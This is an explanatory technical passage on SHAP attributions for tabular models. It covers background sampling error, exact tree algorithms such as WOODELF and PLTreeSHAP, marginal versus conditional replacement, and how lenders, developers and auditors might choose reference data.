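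On German Credit and Diabetes, thinning gave slightly more disagreement about the leading feature than random rows did, but the differences are too small to mean much. On Diabetes, the difference is about 11 of 790 comparisons, and all 790 come from the same 79 patients.

### Retrained models

Retraining the model can also change the top features. Hwang and colleagues measured this effect separately by changing the training seed and keeping the explainer's seed fixed. Retraining usually changed the explanations more than drawing new references did on German Credit and Diabetes, but it changed them less on ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit.

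A likely reason is that models trained on tens of thousands of rows resemble one another more closely than models trained on fewer rows, while a background sample of 100 rows is just as noisy whatever the dataset's size. If so, background sampling matters most, relative to retraining, on large datasets, where people are also most likely to sample.

Using every row as a reference wouldn't remove the variation that comes from retraining the model. *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* examined Shapley explanations on three risk-assessment datasets and found that models with very similar overall performance could produce quite different explanations for the same case. Uncertainty about the prediction did not reliably indicate that the explanations would differ.

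Correlated features make such differences more likely, because a model can rely on either one and predict about equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that "worst perimeter" and "worst area", two measurements with a correlation of 0.98, changed places in the importance ranking 48% of the time across 50 models trained on breast cancer data, which is close to chance.

### Conditional SHAP

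Conditional SHAP takes the relationships between features into account, but its rankings can vary between runs too. Hwang and colleagues compared it with ordinary, marginal SHAP on Diabetes, explaining the same two neural networks with both methods:

| Model | Method | Different leading feature | Same top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | Conditional | 5.2% | 85.7% |
| FT-Transformer | Marginal | 7.1% | 73.8% |
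| Simple neural network | Conditional | 5.8% | 82.2% |
| Simple neural network | Marginal | 9.0% | 80.1% |

The conditional explanations were somewhat more stable, but that could be because they used 1,000 random draws from a model of how the features depend on one another, while the marginal ones used 100 background rows. All the conditional runs also used a model fitted to the same 313 training rows, so the comparison doesn't include the variation that a different training set would cause.

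## When can every background row be used?

For some models, using every available row as a reference takes very little computation. In a linear model, the attribution for feature i is w_i × (x_i − the average of feature i over the references), so it depends on the references only through that average. The software can calculate the averages in one pass through the data and then explain any number of rows. The same approach works for any model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. A feature's attribution is then the height of its curve at the explained row's value, minus the curve's average height over the references.

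Logistic regression is linear in log-odds, so full-data attributions are equally easy on that scale. Exact attributions for probabilities are much harder to compute. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) note in *QuadraSHAP* that the problem is #P-hard in general, even if the features are independent, so no known algorithm is fast for every such model.

### Counting references in a decision tree

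A decision tree only checks whether each value is above or below some threshold, so many references are interchangeable. Take a tree that predicts the risk of default from two features:

- With three or fewer recently opened accounts, the risk is 0.1.
- With more than three accounts and an income under $40,000, it is 0.5.
- With more than three accounts and a higher income, it is 0.2.

These three end points are the tree's leaves. We want to use ten references to explain the predicted risk of 0.5 for an applicant with five accounts and an income of $30,000.

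A hybrid row reaches the 0.5 leaf only if it has more than three accounts and a low income. The applicant meets both conditions. If a reference also meets one of them, it doesn't matter which row supplies that feature. If the reference fails it, the value has to come from the applicant. The table shows what this leaf adds to each attribution:

| Reference has more than three accounts | Reference has a low income | Number of references | Values needed from the applicant | Added to accounts | Added to income |
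|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 2 | Income | 0 | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 3 | Accounts | 0.5 | 0 |
| No | No | 4 | Both | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 10 | | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, call each sequence of yes and no answers a decision pattern. They give a formula that works for any leaf. Suppose the leaf's output is w, and a hybrid row reaches it only if p particular features come from the explained row and q others come from the reference. Then:

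- each of the p features gets w / (p × C)
- each of the q features gets −w / (q × C)

Here C is the number of ways to choose p items out of p + q. If the explained row and the reference both fail the same condition, no hybrid row can reach the leaf, so the leaf adds nothing.

The 0.2 leaf requires a high income, which the applicant doesn't have, so the income has to come from the reference. For the four references with few accounts and a high income, p and q are both 1. Each of these references adds 0.1 to accounts and −0.1 to income. Averaging over all ten references gives:

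| Leaf | Accounts | Income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | −0.07 | 0 |
| Attribution | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The attributions add up to 0.34, which is the prediction of 0.5 minus the base value of 0.16. With ten million references in the same proportions, the software would have more rows to count, but the rest of the calculation would be the same.

An ensemble sums or averages the outputs of many trees, so its attributions are the sums or averages of the trees' attributions. For boosted classifiers, such as those from XGBoost, the trees' outputs usually add up to log-odds. Counting patterns tree by tree therefore gives exact attributions for the log-odds, not for the probability.

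### Pairs of rows or single rows

The SHAP library's interventional TreeSHAP compares every explained row with every reference, so its running time grows with the number of explained rows times the number of references. PLTreeSHAP, from *Interventional SHAP Values and Interaction Values for Piecewise Linear Regression Trees* (Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2023), groups references that take the same paths through a tree, so its running time grows with the sum of the two numbers.

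PLTreeSHAP also handles trees with a linear model at each leaf. The references in a group are then no longer fully interchangeable, because the output depends on their exact values. But because the leaf models are linear, the software needs only each group's size and average feature values.

Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, WOODELF, also counts references by pattern. It then calculates the result for every possible pattern of the explained row, so explaining another row takes only one lookup per leaf. The calculations are mostly operations on large arrays, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly.

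They tested it on two datasets, using 100 trees of depth 6, with at most six conditions on the path to any leaf. The KDD Cup data describe network connections, some of them attacks, and have 127 features. They include about 3 million rows to explain and 4.9 million references, or 14.6 trillion pairs but only 7.9 million rows in total. The IEEE-CIS data describe card payments, some of them fraudulent, and include about 472,000 rows to explain and 118,000 references.

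| Method | KDD Cup | IEEE-CIS |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP library | 8 years (estimated) | 10 days (estimated) |
| GPUTreeSHAP, on a GPU | 3 months (estimated) | 14 hours (estimated) |
| PLTreeSHAP | 44 minutes | 245 seconds |
| WOODELF, on a CPU | 162 seconds | 12 seconds |
| WOODELF, on a GPU | 16 seconds | 10 seconds |

For models like these, running time is no longer a good reason to sample the background data. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment with the Give Me Some Credit data, using all 36,000 training rows as the background would have avoided the sampling errors in the decision tree's explanations.

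Even the older algorithm can use all the data if there are only a few rows to explain. Eight years for 3 million rows with 4.9 million references is about 85 seconds per row. With 36,000 references and a model of the same size, each row would take less than a second, although the user would have to raise the SHAP library's default limit of 100 references.

### Deep trees

The number of possible patterns doubles with every condition on the path to a leaf. For each leaf and feature, WOODELF builds a table with a row for every pattern of the explained row and a column for every pattern of the reference. With D conditions, up to 3^D entries are nonzero, which is 729 at depth 6 and more than 14 million at depth 15.

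*WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduces this to 2^D, or about 33,000 at depth 15. If both rows meet a condition, it doesn't matter which one supplies the feature. The table entry for that case is therefore the sum of two others, one where only the explained row meets the condition and one where only the reference does, so the software doesn't have to calculate it separately. The new version also merges conditions on the same feature, which shortens many patterns.

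The test used the IEEE-CIS data and a model with 100 trees, with about 118,000 rows to explain and 472,000 background rows. It ran on a computer with 50 GB of memory.

| Depth | SHAP library (estimated) | PLTreeSHAP | WOODELF | WOODELF-HD, CPU | WOODELF-HD, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33 days | 186 seconds | 12 seconds | 14 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 12 | 97 days | 3.8 hours | 58 minutes | 104 seconds | 99 seconds |
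| 15 | 134 days | 12.8 hours (estimated) | 36 hours (estimated) | 285 seconds | 171 seconds |
| 18 | 173 days | Out of memory | Out of memory | 24 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| 21 | 209 days | Out of memory | Out of memory | 3 hours | 12 minutes |

Trees this deep occur in practice. LightGBM, a popular package for boosted trees, sets no depth limit by default, and Wettenstein and colleagues cite a study of 38 datasets which found that the best maximum depth for XGBoost was around 13.

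The new method's running time still grows exponentially with depth, and no known algorithm avoids this while keeping running time proportional to the number of background rows plus the number of explained rows. The older method could be faster for very deep trees when only a few rows are explained. At depth 21, the SHAP library would take an estimated two and a half minutes or so per explained row, so ten rows would take about 25 minutes.

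### Partial dependence plots

The same counting works for partial dependence plots, because each point is the value of a one-feature coalition. *WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) creates an artificial row for each value to be plotted and calculates that coalition value instead of the Shapley value. On a dataset of 400,000 rows, the method was up to six times as fast as the best earlier method and up to 100,000 times as fast as the scikit-learn library.

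A tree's output changes only at its thresholds, so calculating one point between each pair of neighbouring thresholds gives the whole curve. The result has no background sampling error and no gaps between the plotted values.

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) showed that partial dependence plots and SHAP attributions come from the same breakdown of a model into single-feature effects and interactions. In the loan example, the partial dependence plot for accounts is at 0.32 for the applicant's value, 0.16 above the base value. Income alone adds 0.06, and the interaction between the two features adds the remaining 0.12. SHAP splits the interaction equally between them, so the attribution for accounts is 0.16 + 0.12/2 = 0.22.

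### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

Another version of TreeSHAP, called path-dependent TreeSHAP, needs no background data. It uses the number of training rows that reached each node of the tree, which the model stores during training. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by those numbers. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) describes it as the most widely used version of SHAP for trees. It is also the default in shapiq.

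Path-dependent TreeSHAP draws no sample, so it has no background sampling error, but it also calculates something different. Suppose the ten references in our example are the training data, and four of the ten people have low incomes. The tree checks accounts first, so only three people reach the income condition, and one of those three has a low income. When income is missing, path-dependent TreeSHAP therefore gives a low income a weight of 1/3 instead of 4/10.

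We could also build a tree that checks income first and makes exactly the same predictions. Path-dependent TreeSHAP explains it differently:

| Method | Accounts | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP, all ten references, either tree | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Path-dependent, accounts checked first | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Path-dependent, income checked first | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The differences here are small, but they arise because the two features are correlated, and more training data won't remove them if the proportions stay the same. Even with correlated features, the two versions of TreeSHAP agree if every tree in the ensemble has only one condition and the training data serve as the references. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that the two versions give different attributions whenever features are correlated.

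Path-dependent TreeSHAP isn't conditional SHAP either. Among the four people with low incomes, one has more than three accounts, so conditional replacement would use a weight of 1/4 when the number of accounts is missing. For the tree that checks accounts first, path-dependent TreeSHAP uses 3/10, the proportion among all ten people.

Users can get path-dependent values without asking for them. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu give the example of passing an XGBoost model to the SHAP library's TreeExplainer without background data. The library then returns path-dependent values that XGBoost calculates. Someone who later adds background data may see the attributions change and mistake the whole difference for sampling error.

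### Neural networks and other models

No comparable shortcut is known for neural networks in general. Their output usually changes with every small change in a reference, so the software can't treat thousands of references as identical. It can still use all of them if there are few rows to explain. Baniecki and colleagues estimate that explaining 9,000 rows of the Adult data would take about 30 hours, which is 12 seconds per row, so a lender with a similar model could use all 9,045 references to explain a single refusal.

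Recent work has made exact calculations possible for more neural networks, but mainly by changing how the coalitions are handled. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper and lower limit on the network's output for a whole group of coalitions at once. If the limits are too far apart, it splits the group according to whether the coalitions include a certain feature, then recalculates the limits. The attributions are exact when the limits meet.

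This worked for networks with up to 2^25 (about 34 million) coalitions, while the SHAP library's exact method ran out of memory above 2^20. For one dataset with 60 features, the algorithm took 13 seconds to find each attribution to within 10% of the network's output. But these tests used only 100 background rows, so the exact results had as much background sampling error as any other explanation based on those rows.

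Some models, such as the Cox model for survival times and Poisson regression for counts, multiply one factor per feature instead of adding them. For these models, Mohammadi and colleagues replace the sum over all coalitions with an integral they can evaluate exactly using d/2 points, rounded up, where d is the number of features. Fewer points are enough if the user accepts a small error.

The running time still grows with the number of references, but it can be short enough to use all of them. Explaining one patient with a Cox model of 396,065 features took 0.36 seconds with 30 references, and the result was within one in a million of the integral. If the time grows in proportion, using all 383 patients in the training data would take about five seconds.

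One can also train a simpler model to approximate the network and compute exact attributions for that model. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* mentions using tree ensembles this way, and *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) does something similar with a model built from products of features. The attributions can be wrong for the network wherever the two models differ.

A tree model that imitates the network could be more useful as a control variate, because WOODELF can calculate the tree model's full-data attribution and therefore its exact sampling error for any background sample. If the two models' single-reference attributions had a correlation of 0.9, the best correction would reduce the network's standard error by about 56%, roughly the same reduction as using five times as many references. These figures follow from the general formula for control variates, but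 the approach still needs testing on real networks, where the correlation could be much lower.

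## Is the full-data explanation the right target?

Using every available row as a reference removes the background sampling error, but the result only explains why a prediction differs from the dataset's average prediction, which is not the comparison everyone wants. Baniecki and colleagues call the full-data explanation the "ground truth" and measure sample-based explanations against it, while Merrick and Taly think people should choose references to suit their question. Researchers who favour conditional SHAP object to marginal replacement itself, because it runs the model on unrealistic rows no matter how many references it uses.

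Baniecki and colleagues used only the validation set as their "full data". For the Adult data, another 36,177 training rows could have served as references. For large datasets, they also cut the validation set to 20 times the size of the compressed sample. Their results show how well a sample reproduces the explanation from a larger set of rows, which may not be the explanation a user needs.

### Choosing references to fit the question

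Merrick and Taly draw on research in cognitive psychology suggesting that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. If grading software gives a student's work a B+, they would compare it with work that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with everything the class submitted.

They apply the same idea to the rejected loan applicant, whose score was 0.28. The table shows the attributions with all applicants as references and with only the accepted ones:

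| | All applicants | Accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address feature | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Base value | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Three features that seemed not to matter now account for almost a third of the total. Sampling error can't explain the change, since the 95% confidence intervals were no wider than ±0.0007.

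Only 15% of applications pass the cut-off, so 85% of the references in the first column are other rejected applicants. The full-data attribution is the average of the two groups' attributions, weighted by their shares. For the debt-to-income ratio to average 0.00 overall and 0.03 among accepted applicants, it must be close to zero among rejected ones. This applicant's debts therefore distinguish them from accepted applicants but hardly from other rejected ones.

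Even after choosing a group, one still needs to sample from it. The accepted applicants form a dataset with its own full-data attribution, and a sample of them has a background sampling error that follows the usual formula. Baniecki and colleagues' approach is therefore compatible with Merrick and Taly's, because one can choose the group first and then measure how well a sample represents it.

It is better to select the group from the full data and then draw the sample. A random sample of 100 applicants would include only about 15 accepted ones, and using just those 15 would make the standard error about 2.6 times as large as with 100 accepted applicants. If the group is small enough, the explainer can use all of it.

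Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest instead explaining a loan refusal with a single reference that matches the applicant on anything the applicant can't change, such as age. Replacing the applicant's age with the same age has no effect, so age gets an attribution of zero and the explanation covers only features the applicant could change. But somebody has to choose this reference, and readers have to understand how the explanation depends on it. Where no single reference stands out, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over random ones, as SHAP does.

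### When references cancel out

The average can also hide large attributions that differ in sign between references. In Merrick and Taly's bicycle model, positive and negative attributions for the hour of the day nearly cancelled, leaving an average of only 3 rentals. Yet the hour had the largest absolute attribution of any feature for more than 60% of the references. Adding references makes the average more precise but doesn't stop the cancelling.

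Their income model has the same problem. They explained a surprisingly low prediction for someone with a lot of education, and then used k-means to group the references by the attributions they produced:

| Share of references | Average prediction for the group | Attribution of education | Attribution of marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.08 | −0.21 |
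| 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.28 |
| 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 | −0.14 |
| All references | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

Education raised the prediction compared with 28% of the references and lowered it sharply compared with 2.1%, though it seems irrelevant in the last line. More than half the references resembled the explained person and contributed almost nothing.

Some differences between these groups are inevitable, because k-means formed them by separating references with different attributions. The groups are a good starting point for finding a comparison that makes sense to a reader, such as a comparison with people who have high predicted incomes. Merrick and Taly also recommend at least checking the variance or interquartile range of the single-reference attributions before relying on their average.

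### Why a k-means background changes the target

Clustering the background rows before computing attributions replaces them with cluster centres. Hwang and colleagues point out that this changes the coalition values, so the explainer estimates different Shapley values. Grouping the attributions afterwards leaves the background rows unchanged.

For the model f(x) = x², the output at the explained row, x = 2, is 4. If half the references are at 0 and half at 2, the model's average output over them is 2, so the attribution is 4 − 2 = 2. If k-means replaces them all with a single centre at x = 1, the output there is 1, so the attribution is 4 − 1 = 3.

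The problem doesn't arise with a linear model if the explainer weights each centre by the size of its cluster and doesn't round the centres, because the averages then stay the same. With other models, the difference usually shrinks as the number of clusters grows, and it disappears when every row has its own cluster.

The difference between the k-means and full-data explanations is an error only if the user wanted the full-data explanation. For someone who deliberately compares a borrower with a few typical profiles, the k-means explanation is correct. But most people who use k-means probably do so to save time and want the full-data explanation.

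### Rows that could never occur

The debate over conditional SHAP is about the hybrid rows that marginal replacement creates. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives the example of a loan model that uses both age and life stage, where age determines life stage. The applicant is 35 with life stage "middle", and one reference is 63 with life stage "older". Marginal replacement can combine them into a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older".

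KernelSHAP gave life stage the largest attribution, 0.23. RelShap, which allows only combinations that follow the rules of the original database, gave it zero. Both calculations used every reference and every coalition, so a larger background sample wouldn't have changed either result.

According to *shapr*, the model's output for such combinations has little practical relevance, and explanations based on them can mislead when features are strongly dependent. *InstaSHAP* (2025) also criticizes marginal methods for emphasizing the model's algebra too much and the statistical structure of the data too little.

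Janzing and colleagues defend marginal replacement by distinguishing a person's real characteristics from the numbers a program receives. A person's age and life stage change together, but the program receives them as separate inputs, so we can set one without changing the other. They argue that to learn how the output depends on one input, we should set that input and let the others vary as they normally do, without adjusting them to match. Averaging the outputs then gives the marginal average.

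Conditional replacement can give credit to inputs the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression, and it used only three of the ten available features. Conditional SHAP also gave the other seven nonzero attributions.

Lee and colleagues built an artificial model to show the opposite danger. The model outputs 1 for people over 50 and 0 for everyone else, but on impossible rows it adds an amount that depends on life stage. Marginal replacement broke the rule linking age to life stage in 31.8% of coalitions. As the added amount grew, KernelSHAP increasingly ranked life stage above age, although life stage has no effect on the prediction for any real person. Conditional SHAP broke the rule in only 4.8% of coalitions, but it still ranked life stage first for a substantial share of the people explained.

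This experiment doesn't refute Janzing and colleagues, because the program does respond to life stage on those rows. That response matters only if someone will submit such a row. A lender that calculates life stage from age can ignore it, but a developer worried about data-entry errors would want to know about it.

Impossible rows are common. In Lee and colleagues' tests on nine datasets, an average of 64% to 74% of coalitions broke at least one dependency between features, depending on the type of data and the estimator. The effect on the attributions depends on how the model responds to these rows. If its output changes little on them, the explanation may be much the same.

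### The sampling problem in conditional SHAP

Conditional replacement makes sampling harder because it needs rows that match the explained row on the kept features. Suppose there are 10,000 rows and each kept feature independently matches 10% of them. A coalition of three features then has about ten matching rows, and a coalition of five usually has none.

Sundararajan and Najmi describe an extreme case, in which the explained row is in the dataset but shares no feature value with any other row. As soon as one feature is kept, the only matching row is the explained row itself. Whichever feature comes first therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. In their diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise to the features caused this. Counting nearby values as matches helps, but the attributions then depend on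 how close the values must be, and they found no clear way to choose that.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, but notes that the true conditional distribution is usually unknown. Most software therefore estimates how the features depend on one another. Switching from marginal to conditional SHAP thus replaces doubt about unrealistic rows with doubt about the accuracy of the estimated distribution. If the software draws random values from that distribution, sampling error also remains.

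### Explaining the model or the data

Chen and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice should depend on the application, and test one case of each kind.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on Lending Club data, ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional SHAP values, and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted log-odds of default much more than following the conditional one. The test favours marginal SHAP by design, since in a linear model the marginal attribution is exactly the change caused by setting a feature to its average. Even so, the marginal attribution is what an applicant needs to know to change the bank's score, provided they can change one feature without changing the others.

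The second case used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, then trained a lasso model, which tends to pick a few features from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP. Sharing credit among correlated genes helps a researcher choosing genes for further experiments, who cares about the biology rather than which gene the model happened to pick.

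Changing the model worked about as well. Marginal SHAP also recovered more of the true genes with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features. Training the elastic net took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional attributions took six hours. For this kind of question, changing the model may be better than changing the explanation method.

### The dataset as a sample of a population

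Baniecki and colleagues assume that the rows of a dataset are independent draws from an underlying distribution. If so, the full-data attribution is also an estimate of the population's attribution, with a standard error of σ/√n.

The full-data explanation still has considerable sampling error when the dataset is small. With all 313 training rows of Hwang and colleagues' Diabetes data as references, the standard error for estimating the population explanation is 57% of what it would be with 100 random rows. For Give Me Some Credit, which has 36,000 training rows, the ratio is about 5%, so the distinction between dataset and population hardly matters.

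These figures apply only if the rows are representative. A lender's records describe past applicants, so if different kinds of people start applying, adding more old records won't make the references resemble the new applicants. Developers also sometimes balance a training set so that half the borrowers in it defaulted, even if far fewer do in reality. An explanation based on that set compares the applicant with a much riskier group than the lender's real customers.

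Lee and colleagues argue that it makes little difference whether the references come from the training data or the whole dataset, as long as the two have similar distributions. A calculation supports this claim. If 800 of 1,000 rows are randomly chosen for training, attributions from the training rows typically differ from those from all the rows by 0.016σ. Lee and colleagues also warn that heavily skewed references can distort the results.

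Their argument is about which large dataset to use, and it doesn't show that a small sample is good enough. With a random 100 of the same 1,000 rows, the typical difference is 0.095σ, six times as large, even though those rows also come from the same distribution.

### What different users need

A rejected applicant usually wants to know how they differ from people the lender accepted. For that question, accepted applicants are better references than the whole dataset, but sample size matters more than the choice of population because the applicant will probably see only one explanation.

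Developers who want to know how a model uses its inputs have good reason to choose marginal replacement. While they are building the model, the training data are a reasonable source of references. Once the model is in use, recent inputs are a better source if the customers have changed.

An auditor often has to judge how a model will treat future applicants, so the population matters more. The auditor also faces a harder choice between marginal and conditional replacement. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years without using body mass index, and conditional SHAP still gave the index some importance because it was correlated with features the model did use. An auditor could use conditional SHAP to check whether other features stand in for a characteristic the developers left out, although Chen and colleagues note that simpler correlation checks can do the same.

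But conditional SHAP can also make discrimination look milder. For the hiring model that recommends every man and ignores lifting, it splits the credit equally between gender and lifting, which Merrick and Taly consider misleading from a fairness perspective. Both versions are therefore worth calculating, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates both for a tool that checks for unequal treatment.

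Because someone can select a background sample to mislead an auditor, auditors should draw their own references whenever they have access to the data.
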